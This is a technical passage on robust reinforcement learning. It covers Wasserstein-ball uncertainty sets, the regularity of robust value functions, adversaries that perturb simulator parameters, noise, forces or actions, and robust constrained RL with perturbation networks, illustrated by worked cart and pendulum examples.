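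Above the threshold, the value function may still be Hölder continuous, meaning that states at distance $d$ differ in value by at most a constant times $d^\beta$, with $\beta$ below 1. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning and optimal control*, derive the exponent from the time a displacement needs to grow to the size of the whole state space. On a 10 m track with $K=1.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a displacement of 1 mm can grow to 10 m in about 97 steps, when 38 per cent of the discounted weight still lies ahead. A displacement of 0.001 mm takes about 169 steps, which leaves 18 per cent, so making the displacement a thousand times smaller only roughly halves the part of the return that it can affect.

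Harder and Peitz also show that, at least for linear rewards, $K$ and $\gamma$ alone are not enough to improve such bounds much. They cite the extreme case of the map $x \mapsto 4x(1-x)$ on $[0,1]$. With reward $x$ and a discount factor of at least 0.5, its value function is not differentiable at any point.

### A steep value function from smooth ingredients

Wang and Blanchet give a simpler example. The state lies between 0 and 1, there is only one action, and each step doubles the state until it reaches 1, so the next state is $f(x)=\min\{2x,1\}$. For some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the discount factor is $\gamma=2^{-\alpha}$ and the reward is

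$$r(x)=x^\alpha-\gamma f(x)^\alpha .$$

The reward $r$ is 0 up to $x=\tfrac12$ and then rises to $1-\gamma$ at $x=1$. Both $f$ and $r$ are Lipschitz. Rearranging the definition of $r$ gives $x^\alpha=r(x)+\gamma f(x)^\alpha$. This is the Bellman equation, so the value function is $v(x)=x^\alpha$. Its slope grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

A state at $2^{-n}$ needs $n$ steps to reach 1, where it collects rewards worth 1 in total, so its value is $\gamma^n$. A state at 0 never leaves and has value 0. Halving the distance to 0 multiplies the value only by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, which means $\alpha=0.0145$, a state one millionth from 0 has value 0.82.

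An adversary with a radius of one millionth can remove all of that value. At every step, the state would double from one millionth to two millionths, but the adversary moves it back to one millionth. Therefore, no bound proportional to the radius can hold near 0.

### Why a Wasserstein ball restores regularity

Wang and Blanchet's main theorem is that the optimal robust value function is Lipschitz for every positive Wasserstein radius, even when the ordinary one is not. It covers non-negative rewards and any finite order $p$, and it assumes that the reward and the nominal kernel are Lipschitz, with no condition on $\gamma K$. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, values are at most $H=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the argument gives a Lipschitz constant of at most

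$$L_r+p\,2^{p-1}\,\frac{K\,H}{\varepsilon}.$$

The constant grows like $1/\varepsilon$ as the radius shrinks. The full theorem also covers unbounded spaces and rewards that grow with the state, provided the state does not drift outwards too fast.

The proof compares two states $x$ and $x'$ under the same action:

1. Their nominal next-state distributions are at most $\rho=K\,d(x,x')$ apart.
2. By the triangle inequality, any distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the nominal one at $x$ is within $\varepsilon+\rho$ of the nominal one at $x'$. The larger ball at $x'$ therefore contains the ball at $x$, so its worst expected value is no higher than the worst value at $x$.
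3. The extra radius cannot help the adversary much. At multiplier $\lambda$, the dual formula gives at most $H-\lambda\varepsilon^p$. The worst-case value cannot be negative, so the best multiplier is at most $H/\varepsilon^p$. For $\rho\le\varepsilon$, the extra radius adds at most $p2^{p-1}\varepsilon^{p-1}\rho$ to the budget, which lowers the worst-case value by at most $p2^{p-1}H\rho/\varepsilon$. For $\rho>\varepsilon$ that expression exceeds $H$, so the limit holds trivially.
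4. The worst value at $x'$ with the original radius is thus at most the worst value at $x$ plus $p2^{p-1}H\rho/\varepsilon$. Exchanging the two states gives the opposite inequality. Adding the difference in rewards and taking the best action completes the step.

This argument doesn't use the steepness of the value estimate being updated, so a robust update turns any continuous non-negative estimate that is at most $H$ into one that satisfies the bound above. If the first estimate is 0, every later estimate satisfies the bound, and so does their limit. An ordinary update instead turns a Lipschitz constant $L$ into $L_r+\gamma KL$, which can grow without bound as updates are repeated.

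On the steep part of the value function in the doubling example, an adversary with an order-1 radius $\varepsilon$ can keep every state from 0 to $\varepsilon$ in that range, so these states are worth 0. A state slightly higher, at $\varepsilon+y$, would move to $2\varepsilon+2y$ under the nominal kernel. The radius lets the adversary send a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+2y)$ of the probability to $\varepsilon$ instead, where the value is 0. Since no state is worth more than 1, the value at $\varepsilon+y$ is at most $2\gamma y/\varepsilon$, a bound that falls to 0 in proportion to $y$.

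This works only if the adversary can split the probability. Under a hard limit (the ball of infinite order), it can only move the whole state back by $\varepsilon$. A state at $\varepsilon+y$ then goes to $\varepsilon+2y$, so the distance from $\varepsilon$ doubles at every step, as the distance from 0 did before. The steep part therefore moves from 0 to $\varepsilon$ instead of disappearing. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a state one millionth above $\varepsilon$ has a value of about 0.8, compared with at most 0.0002 under order 1. The theorem's constant also grows without limit as $p$ increases, so the hard limit in state-conservative policy optimisation has no such guarantee.

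A Kullback–Leibler ball leaves this deterministic example unchanged. The proof fails at the second step because the divergence between point masses on two different next states is infinite, so no finite enlargement of one ball contains the other. A total-variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ multiplies the discount factor by $1-\varepsilon$ here, since it moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability to state 0. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value function becomes Lipschitz only when the radius reaches about 0.495.

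Random noise in the system itself has a similar smoothing effect. Harder and Peitz prove that adding Gaussian noise at every step makes the value function differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable. Their gradient formula implies a bound on the value function's slope that scales inversely with the noise's standard deviation. Wang and Blanchet also give a version of their theorem for an adversary that perturbs the noise distribution.

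Regularity helps with approximating the robust value, for example on a grid, but it does not limit how much value is lost to robustness. The value-loss bound also holds with the robust value's Lipschitz constant in place of $L$. Substituting $KH/\varepsilon$ for that constant cancels the radius and leaves $\gamma KH/(1-\gamma)$, which for $K=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ is 99 times the largest possible value. With the same $K$ and $\gamma$, rewards between 0 and 1, and an order-1 radius of 0.01, $KH/\varepsilon$ is about 10,000, so a grid needs a spacing of 0.0001 to guarantee an approximation error below 1.

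### The gap between robust and ordinary values

Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, compare the optimal robust value with the optimal value under the true kernel, which may differ from the nominal one. If the true kernel lies in the ball, the robust value is never higher, and the gap is at most

$$\frac{2\,L_r\,\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}.$$

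The denominator is written as a double sum. The factor 2 appears because the true kernel and the worst-case kernel can lie on opposite sides of the nominal kernel, up to $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the true kernel is the nominal one, the factor drops out. The term $1+\gamma$ replaces the earlier $\gamma$ because the reward here may depend on the next state, so a displacement affects the reward of the same step as well as later ones.

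The bound requires that the reward is Lipschitz in the state, action and next state, that the action set is compact, and that the true kernel has $K<1/\gamma$. If the reward is bounded, the nominal kernel only has to be continuous. For order 1 on an unbounded space, the reward must be bounded. The state dimension does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the constants and the radius a designer needs.

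Their numerical example is the coin game from their Q-learning paper, changed so that a tie carries no penalty. The next throw does not depend on the previous one, so $K=0$. With $L_r=1$, $\gamma=0.45$, and true coins that are fair, as assumed, the bound is $1.45\varepsilon/0.55$, or about $2.64\varepsilon$.

After a throw with 5 heads, the ordinary optimal value is 0.38. The robust agent can always refuse to bet and earn 0, so the real gap cannot exceed 0.38 at any radius, but the bound at $\varepsilon=1$ is about seven times that. For very small order-1 radii, the slopes of the value function give the exact loss, which is about $0.80\varepsilon$ after 5 heads and $1.59\varepsilon$ after none. The bound is then too high by a factor of 3.3 after 5 heads and 1.7 after none. This is a favourable case, since the discount factor is low and nothing accumulates through the dynamics.

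In control problems with $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K))$ is already 10,000 for $K=1$. The bounds are calculated as if the steepest slope and the largest stretching occurred everywhere and the adversary could exploit both at every step, which a stabilising policy may prevent.

How far a next state is displaced indicates the change in value only when nearby states have similar values. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 random ten-state systems, paired each with a random model, and compared the model's error with the error in the predicted values. The Wasserstein error predicted the value error better than total variation or the Kullback–Leibler divergence when each state's reward was its index, but had no advantage when the rewards were random.

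### A jump at a safety boundary

The betting reward jumps from a loss through a tie to a win. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 only because the number of heads is always a whole number, which spreads the jump over a distance of at least 1. On a continuous track, a reward with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a cart earns 1 per step until it falls off the track, and its policy returns it at every step to a spot 10 cm from the edge. Without an adversary, every position on the track is worth 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, and every position beyond the edge is worth 0. The adversary has a radius of 1 mm, as in the example where the total loss was 0.99. It does best to push the cart just over the edge with the highest probability it can afford, $(0.001/0.1)^p$ per step:

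| Order | Chance of a fall per step | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 99.0 |
| Infinite | 0 | 100 |

An order-1 adversary with a radius of 1 mm halves the value. The general bound does not distinguish between these cases. If the designer smooths the drop over the last centimetre, $L$ becomes 10,000 per metre and the bound is 990, although the cart can lose at most 100. A useful calculation has to include the distance to the edge and the order of the ball, which a single Lipschitz constant leaves out.

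Wang and Blanchet's theorem does not rule out the jump either. The policy brings the cart back from just inside the edge, but a cart just beyond it has fallen permanently, so the nominal kernel also jumps there and is not Lipschitz. Under order 1, the robust value still drops from 50.3 to 0 at the edge.

Noise can make the change across such a boundary more gradual. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that if the kernel is Lipschitz in total variation, the probability of eventually reaching a given region changes at a limited rate with state and action. If the next position has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, moving its mean by 1 mm changes the distribution by about 0.04 in total variation. In a noiseless simulator, any shift changes the distribution by 1, so the condition fails. To extend the result from state-action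 pairs to states, the paper also requires that the available actions not change abruptly between neighbouring states. A cart that can brake just inside the edge but can do nothing beyond it also violates this requirement.

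## Perturbing noise or simulator parameters instead of the next state

The bounds in the previous section cover every displacement within the radius, including ones that no physical error would cause. For example, if a pole stands upright and still, an adversary that moves the next state freely can tilt it by 0.02 radians and leave its angular velocity at zero. To tilt that far and stop within a 0.05 s step, the pole would need an angular acceleration of 32 rad/s² for half the step and an equal deceleration for the other half. That is more than twice the angular acceleration of a one-metre pole falling from horizontal, and no error in the pole's mass or length would produce it.

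The tilted pole is in an ordinary state, and only the transition to it is implausible. Defending against that transition may reduce reward for no benefit, and a smaller radius does not solve this because it also excludes plausible errors. The alternative is to let the adversary change a cause of the next state, such as a mass, a force or a noise term, and use the simulator to compute the next state.

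### Varying the simulator's parameters

In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) first let the adversary train a neural network as the transition model. On Cart-Pole, the networks fitted the training data but changed the pole's angle without changing its angular velocity. The problem was worse for robots with more coordinates. They therefore gave the adversary a physics simulator with a vector $\phi$ of adjustable parameters, such as densities and friction, so that every transition follows the simulator's mechanics. The parameters stay fixed during a run, so the adversary is not rectangular.

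A Wasserstein distance still limits the adversary. The original constraint keeps the squared order-2 distance from the nominal kernel below $\varepsilon$ at every state-action pair, which gives infinitely many constraints in a continuous space. Abdullah and colleagues instead constrain the average of this squared distance, $W(\phi)$, over pairs that a policy with uniformly random actions visits in the nominal simulator. The average allows larger perturbations at some pairs if others are smaller, though the parameters common to all pairs limit how far the adversary can concentrate the perturbation on a few. Because $\varepsilon$ limits a squared distance, the corresponding radius is $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

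Computing $W(\phi)$ for every candidate would be slow, so the method approximates it near the nominal parameters $\phi_0$. There the distance is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. The first term that remains is quadratic:

$$W(\phi)\approx\tfrac12(\phi-\phi_0)^{\top}H_0(\phi-\phi_0)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $H_0$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $W$ at $\phi_0$. If $g$ is the gradient of the current policy's return with respect to the parameters, the most harmful choice to first order is

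$$\phi=\phi_0-\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^{\top}H_0^{-1}g}}\;H_0^{-1}g.$$

This is the earlier formula for the worst displacement under a quadratic ground cost, applied to parameters instead of coordinates.

For the cart, the parameters are its mass, nominally 1 kg, and the deceleration $h$ caused by a slope. The random policy picks accelerations uniformly between −2 and 2 m/s². Changing the mass by a fraction $u$ has a transport cost of about $0.0033u^2$, and adding the slope has a transport cost of $0.0025h^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, a typical velocity error of 0.01 m/s, the adversary can either change the mass by 17 per cent or add a slope that decelerates the cart by 0.2 m/s². If the return falls equally fast per unit of $u$ and of $h$, the adversary combines the two, making the cart 11 per cent heavier and adding 0.15 m/s² of deceleration.

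The approximation is rough at this size. The true transport cost is 46 per cent above the budget for a cart 17 per cent lighter, and 27 per cent below it for one 17 per cent heavier. These costs also depend on the random policy. If random actions never get a robot moving quickly, changing a parameter that matters only at speed, such as air drag, has almost no transport cost, so the adversary can change it enormously.

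Most simulators do not provide derivatives, so the method estimates them from trial runs. It adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter, records the return $R(\phi+\xi)$ or the distance $W(\phi_0+\xi)$, and averages:

$$\nabla R(\phi)\approx\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,R(\phi+\xi)\big],\qquad H_0\approx\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[W(\phi_0+\xi)\Big(\frac{\xi\xi^{\top}}{\sigma^2}-I\Big)\Big].$$

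The first formula gives more weight to changes that raise the return, so the average points towards higher return. Abdullah and colleagues state both formulas as equalities, but their proofs drop higher-order terms, so the formulas are generally only approximations for small $\sigma$. The Hessian does not depend on the policy being trained, so one estimate before training is enough.

Training then alternates between updating the simulator parameters and updating the policy. The adversary moves the parameters towards the worst case while the policy stays fixed, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, then improves the policy in the resulting simulator. Because the adversary follows local gradients, it may miss a worse combination of parameters farther away.

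### The 2019 experiments and a later parameter adversary

Abdullah and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks in MuJoCo, a physics engine. On an inverted pendulum with pole lengths from 0.3 to 3, it kept higher returns than two ordinary algorithms and two robust ones, one using a force adversary and the other an action adversary. This was an easy test, since the ordinary algorithms also reached the full return of 1,000 over a broad range of lengths. On Hopper and Walker2d, the method kept higher returns as the torso's density changed, but had somewhat lower returns near the nominal density.

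Policies trained with a larger $\varepsilon$ worked in a wider range of simulators. For example, a HalfCheetah policy trained with $\varepsilon=0.03$ handled more combinations of torso density and friction than one trained with $\varepsilon=0.005$. These values of $\varepsilon$ correspond to typical displacements of 0.17 and 0.07 in the state's mixed units.

The hardest test varied every listed parameter at once, 11 for Hopper and 21 for HalfCheetah, in 1,000 simulators each. Returns on Hopper were mostly around 3,000, compared with about 1,000 for PPO. On HalfCheetah they were mostly around 4,500, while PPO's returns were spread almost evenly over a wide range. Policies trained against changes in only friction and torso density did nearly as well, so the robustness extended to parameters the adversary had not changed during training.

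The paper gives these results only as plots. It argues that following gradients works better than sampling simulators when there are many parameters, but it does not include the intended comparison with a sampling method because that method's code was not available. It leaves tests on real machines to future work.

The 2022 method M2TD3 kept the parameter adversary but replaced the Wasserstein constraint with an interval that the designer sets for each parameter. According to *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, the critic takes the simulator parameters as an extra input, so the adversary can follow the critic's gradient instead of estimating one from trial runs.

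Parameter intervals are easy to state, but they do not measure how far the next state moves. A wide interval for a parameter with little effect may move it less than a narrow interval for friction. The limits can also be arbitrary. In the benchmark's Hopper set, torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, but the default is 3.53, so the nominal simulator lies outside the uncertainty set.

### Moving only the noise

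Another way to keep transitions plausible is to write the next state as a function of the state, the action and random noise $w$,

$$s'=f(s,a,w),$$

and to let the adversary change only the distribution of $w$. Wang and Blanchet study this model alongside the one in which the adversary moves the next state directly. The noise has a nominal distribution $\psi_0$, and the adversary can replace it at each step with any $\psi$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$. The function $f$ does not change.

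The limit on noise implies a limit on displacement. Suppose that, for the current state and action, changing the noise by a distance $d$ moves the next state by at most $L_wd$. Take the cheapest plan that turns $\psi_0$ into $\psi$, and apply $f$ to both ends of every move. The result is a plan that turns the nominal next-state distribution into the perturbed one, and each move in it is at most $L_w$ times as long as the original. Hence

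$$W_p\big(f(s,a,\cdot)_{\#}\psi,\;f(s,a,\cdot)_{\#}\psi_0\big)\;\le\;L_w\,W_p(\psi,\psi_0)\;\le\;L_w\,\varepsilon,$$

where $f(s,a,\cdot)_{\#}\psi$ is the distribution of the next state when the noise follows $\psi$. The same argument works for a single coordinate with its own sensitivity. If noise does not enter a coordinate, that sensitivity is zero, and the adversary cannot move the coordinate in that step at all.

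In the running example, let the noise $w$ add to the motor's acceleration. The next velocity is then $1.00+0.05(2+w)$, and the next position is 10.05 m regardless of the noise. A radius of 0.4 m/s² can move all the probability by at most 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 m/s, just enough to reach the 1.08 m/s of the sloping track. The position changes only one step later, by 1 mm, because the cart is slower. Similarly, if the noise is a torque on a pole, the angular velocity changes first and the angle follows.

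Even if the nominal noise is always zero, as in a deterministic simulator, the adversary can move it, provided that $f$ models the effect of nonzero noise.

The sensitivity can vary from state to state. If $w$ is an error in a friction coefficient and friction slows the cart in proportion to its speed, the displacement is also proportional to speed, so the error has no effect on a cart at rest. A gust, however, moves a cart at rest as much as a moving one. The designer has to decide where the noise enters, a physical question that is often easier to answer than how to weight metres against metres per second.

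A limit on the average size of the noise still allows rare extremes. With a transport distance of order 1, the adversary can add 40 m/s² to the motor's acceleration with a probability of 1 per cent, even though the motor can produce only 2 m/s². Limiting the noise to values the motor could plausibly produce prevents this.

Wang and Blanchet point out that the set of possible next-state distributions is usually not a ball in any distance. For the cart, all of them lie on the line at 10.05 m. Their theorem that Wasserstein robustness makes the value function Lipschitz therefore needs a further condition when the noise is perturbed. Roughly, from two nearby states, slightly different noise must be able to produce the same next-state distribution. Noise in the motor cannot do this for two carts at different positions. Wang and Blanchet also give a version that tolerates a mismatch, but some condition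 is necessary, because the value function in the previous section's doubling example stays as steep as before if noise does not enter the example.

### Whether the adversary sees the action

In the noise model, the adversary may choose the noise distribution before or after it knows the agent's action. Suppose a cart has to pass a post on the left or on the right. A wind blowing to the right pushes the cart into the post if it passes on the left, and a wind blowing to the left does so if it passes on the right. The radius is large enough for the adversary to make either wind certain.

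If the adversary sees the action, the cart always crashes. If it knows only the policy, the agent can pick a side by tossing a coin, and the cart succeeds with probability at least one half whatever the wind. Under a deterministic policy, the cart would still always crash, because the adversary could predict the side. This is why the optimal policy is usually random when the adversary does not see the action. Its guarantee is never lower than the best guarantee against an adversary that sees the action, because the agent could still choose a deterministic policy.

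The right version depends on the error. A gust of wind does not depend on the motor command given at the same instant, but wheel slip does if the wheels slip only under hard acceleration, as they may. A distance between the nominal and perturbed distributions cannot determine which version is right, because both adversaries have the same radius.

### Forces and actions as restricted perturbations

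An adversary that pushes the robot or changes its actions also changes the transition kernel, but only in ways that $f$ allows. The displacement bound also applies here, with the force or the action in place of the noise.

Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), a 2017 method by Pinto and coauthors, trains a second policy that applies forces to parts of the simulated robot, such as Hopper's foot. The noisy action adversary of Tessler and colleagues instead mixes its own action into the agent's. The table compares how these two adversaries and an error in mass affect the next velocity, in m/s, of a 1 kg cart moving at 1.00 m/s.

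| Perturbation | Full power | Motor off | Full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mass 25% higher | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Opposing force of 0.4 N | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Action adversary with weight 0.1, always braking | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The heavier cart, the opposing force and the altered action have the same effect at full power but differ elsewhere. An adversary that can change its force or action at every step can reproduce the heavier cart everywhere by always working against the motor. A change in mass cannot reproduce everything such an adversary can do, because it never slows a coasting cart. The action adversary also cannot reproduce the opposing force under full braking, because the motor is already braking as hard as it can.

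Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, replace the mixture with a hard limit: the adversary can change each component of the action by at most $\varepsilon$. They train an extra critic on the update

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

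The minimum is outside the expectation over the agent's action, so the adversary chooses $\delta$ without seeing the action that the policy samples. In the PPO version, however, the policy update finds a separate $\delta$ for each sampled action, so the adversary has more information than the definition gives it. This makes no difference for deterministic policies.

Under the strongest attack on Walker2d, this version of PPO scored 1,936, and the best baseline scored 1,415. The standard errors are 381 and 356, so the gap is about as large as its uncertainty. On Hopper, the scores were 2,575 and 1,852, with much smaller standard errors. When there was no attack, the method also matched or beat the baselines. But all the attacks changed actions, so the results do not show whether the policies would cope with a different mass or friction.

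Zouitine and colleagues ran that kind of test. They trained policies with TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and four robust methods built on it, then varied three masses or friction coefficients on each of five robots. The scores are averages over the robots, on a scale where plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1:

| Method | What changes in training | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|
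| M2TD3 | Parameters, chosen by an adversary | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | Parameters, at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | Forces | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Plain TD3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy action adversary | Actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The two methods that trained on changing parameters ranked highest, unsurprisingly, since the test changes the same parameters. The scores also vary widely between training runs, with reported spreads of about 1 for M2TD3 and domain randomisation in the worst case. The action adversary's poor worst-case average comes mostly from one task, in which a humanoid has to stand up. Its average over the other four robots is about −0.18. Even so, training against altered actions did not protect against altered masses and friction here.

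### Safe transfer with altered actions

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) found in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* that altered actions can sometimes substitute for altered physics. They first train a guide, a policy that explores a simulated course while keeping its safety costs below a limit. The guide then helps a new agent, the student, learn a task in an environment with unknown dynamics. The student acts until it incurs a safety cost, and then the guide takes over.

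To prepare the guide for other dynamics, they mixed random or adversarial disturbances into its actions. They then tested the guides with 64 combinations of mass and friction, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the training values. For a disturbance weight of 0.29, the highest expected costs were:

| Training of the guide | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 805 | 863 | 537 |
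| Random disturbance | 3 | 96 | 859 |
| Adversarial disturbance | 39 | 234 | 700 |
| Cost limit in training | 5 | 8 | 25 |

The disturbances cut the worst cost sharply on the first two courses and raised it on the third, which has the most obstacles. Only one of these guides stayed within its limit. No weight worked on every course. Random disturbances with a weight of 0.12 gave the lowest cost on the third course, 90, but a cost of 874 on the first. The table has one batch of guides per setting, and Zubia and colleagues warn that it cannot show which weight is best. It also gives no reason to prefer adversarial disturbances to random ones.

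A safe guide may still be a poor teacher. Zubia and colleagues point out that a policy that does nothing is often safe under any dynamics but gives the student nothing to learn from. In a test on the second course with 1.5 times the training mass and half the training friction, a guide trained with random disturbances kept the student almost free of violations from the start, unlike an ordinary guide. But on the first course, one robust guide's student violated the safety constraints heavily early in training in the worst environments.

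They prove that a guide is safe in every target environment of a bounded set if it is safe within a large enough distance of the training dynamics. The theorem does not give the disturbance weight needed for that distance, and they note that a link between the two is known only in special cases. Queeney and colleagues directly compare action adversaries with transport perturbations, also under safety constraints.

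### Plausibility against coverage

Each restriction assumes that only certain things can go wrong. If the designer knows that the simulator's only serious error is the cart's mass, an adversary that changes only the mass gives a tighter guarantee than any ball of next states. If the real track has a bump, that guarantee does not apply, however large the range of masses. The 2019 experiments showed robustness to parameters outside the training set, but all the tests used the same simulator and none added something it lacked, such as a loose joint or a delay between command and motion.

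The restrictions also differ in what they require. A parameter adversary needs a simulator whose physics the designer can change, and Abdullah and colleagues' distance estimate also requires starting the nominal and altered simulators from the same state. A force adversary needs a way to push on the robot's body. The noise model requires information about how other noise values would have changed a transition. Nie and colleagues' critic finds its worst actions from recorded transitions, so it can train in an environment that nobody can alter. Moving the recorded next state directly has the same advantage.

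A designer can also choose something in between. Suppose the noise is added to the next state through a fixed matrix, $s'=f(s,a)+Bw$. If $B$ is the identity, the noise ball is the ball of freely moved next states. If the row of $B$ for position is zero, only the velocity can move. With 1 mm per unit of noise in position, 20 mm/s in velocity and a radius of 1, the adversary can slow the cart to the 1.08 m/s of the sloping track, shift it by 1 mm, or do a little of both. When $B$ is invertible, this is the same as using a quadratic ground cost with $M=(BB^{\top})^{-1}$. The set then still allows some implausible transitions, but the designer can make them smaller the more they trust the simulator's mechanics.

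## Transport perturbations in safe reinforcement learning

An adversary that moves recorded next states needs neither a simulator with adjustable physics nor any influence on the machine during training. This is useful in safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must limit harm while earning reward and a live adversary could cause accidents.

### Two worst cases

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent usually receives a cost $c(s,a)$ at each step as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot's joint turns too fast and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit $B$, and the model is called a constrained Markov decision process. The robust version adds an uncertainty set:

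$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} C(\pi,P)\le B,$$

where $C(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted total cost. Queeney and colleagues start from this problem, which they credit to 2021 papers by Mankowitz and coauthors and by Russel and coauthors.

The kernel with the lowest reward need not be the one with the highest cost. Suppose a cart earns more the farther it travels, but incurs a cost once it passes a mark near the end of the track. Under some policy, a tailwind gives a reward of 80 and a cost of 120, and a headwind gives a reward of 50 and a cost of 40. The worst-case reward is 50 and the worst-case cost is 120, but neither wind produces both.

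Using separate kernels for reward and cost does not make the constraint unnecessarily strict, because the cost stays within the limit for every kernel exactly when it does for the worst one. But the worst-case reward and worst-case cost together are worse than what any single kernel in the set would produce. Both winds also lower the reward guarantee. With a cost limit of 100, the policy has to brake earlier in case there is a tailwind, but its reward guarantee is calculated for a headwind, in which braking early is unnecessary.

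A designer can instead use one kernel for both the main cost and the constraints. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds each constraint's cost, weighted by a multiplier, to the main cost and has the adversary choose a kernel to maximize the sum. In the wind example, if $\lambda$ multiplies the gap between the cost and the limit of 100, the agent's score is $80-20\lambda$ in a tailwind and $50+60\lambda$ in a headwind.

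For $\lambda$ below 0.375, the headwind gives the lower score, and its cost of 40 is well within the limit. If the policy stays fixed and the multiplier responds only to the cost under the current worst kernel, the multiplier falls to zero and the violation in a tailwind goes undetected. If $\lambda$ starts above 0.375, the adversary picks the tailwind and the multiplier correctly rises. If the worst case for cost is computed separately, the starting value of $\lambda$ does not matter.

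### Policies that need a memory

With rectangular sets and no constraint, the best robust policy depends only on the current state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives an example, with a total-variation set, where adding a constraint makes the best robust policy depend on more than the current state.

A simpler example works for the same reason. A cart reaches a junction by a fast road, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or by a slow road, which brings neither. It takes the fast road with probability 0.5 under the nominal kernel, and with probability from 0.4 to 0.6 in the uncertainty set. At the junction, the agent chooses a fast or slow road for the second stretch, with the same rewards and costs. The limit on expected cost is 1, and there is no discounting.

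If the agent does not remember how it got to the junction, it must choose the fast road with a fixed probability $q$. Its worst-case cost is $0.6+q$, so $q$ can be at most 0.4, and the worst-case reward is then $0.4+0.4=0.8$. An agent with a memory can take the fast road exactly when the first road was slow, which gives it a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 under every kernel.

The 2025 paper supplies the missing memory by adding a running total to the state, which gives the state one more coordinate. The policies of Queeney and colleagues depend only on the current state, so they may collect less reward than the best policy that meets the same constraint.

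Constraints also complicate the search for a policy. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) let the agent draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and follow it until the end. If some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, then with such mixtures, suitable Lagrange multipliers turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the same optimal value.

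But the unconstrained problem is still hard. In an ordinary robust problem, the robust Bellman operator picks the best action in each state separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that no such operator exists in general when reward and cost have separate worst cases, because how bad an action is then depends on two worst-case value functions, and both depend on what the policy does in the other states.

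They give an efficient method with a proof only for contamination sets, in which the adversary has a fixed probability of replacing the next-state distribution with any other. The worst replacement is the same state wherever the agent is, so the adversary mainly shortens the horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a replacement probability of 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Contamination, like total variation, ignores the distance between states, so this simplification does not carry over to transport balls.

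Evaluating a fixed policy is easier because its reward and cost each have a robust Bellman operator, and repeated updates converge for both. The algorithm of Queeney and colleagues relies on this.

### The perturbation-network algorithm

Queeney and colleagues published their method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2024. It repeats these steps:

1. The current policy acts in the ordinary training environment, and the code stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer.
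2. The code draws 256 stored transitions at random.
3. Two perturbation networks take the state, the action and the next state as inputs, and each outputs a relative change $\delta$ for every coordinate. Training pushes one network towards next states with low future reward and the other towards next states with high future cost.
4. The moved next states enter the Bellman targets of two critics, one for reward and one for cost.
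5. The code updates the critics and then the policy.

Let $v_r$ and $v_c$ be the critics' estimates of future reward and future cost. With the percentage cost from the section on normalised costs, the targets for one stored transition from $s$ to $\hat s'$ are

$$y_r=r+\gamma\,v_r\big(s+(\hat s'-s)(1+\delta_r)\big),\qquad y_c=c+\gamma\,v_c\big(s+(\hat s'-s)(1+\delta_c)\big).$$

If moving forward brings the cart both reward and danger, the reward network might shrink the cart's changes in position and speed by 2 per cent, while the cost network enlarges them by 2 per cent. One recorded transition therefore yields two virtual next states, one used in the reward target and the other in the cost target.

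Each perturbation network has its own multiplier, which acts as the price of the transport budget. For the cost network, training raises

$$\mathbb E\big[v_c(\text{moved next state})\big]-\mu\Big(\mathbb E\|\delta_c\|^2-n\varepsilon^2\Big),\qquad \varepsilon=0.02,$$

where the averages run over stored transitions and $n$ is the number of coordinates. The multiplier $\mu$ rises when the average squared change exceeds the budget and falls when it is below. The cap of 4 per cent on each relative change, twice the radius, is there to keep training stable.

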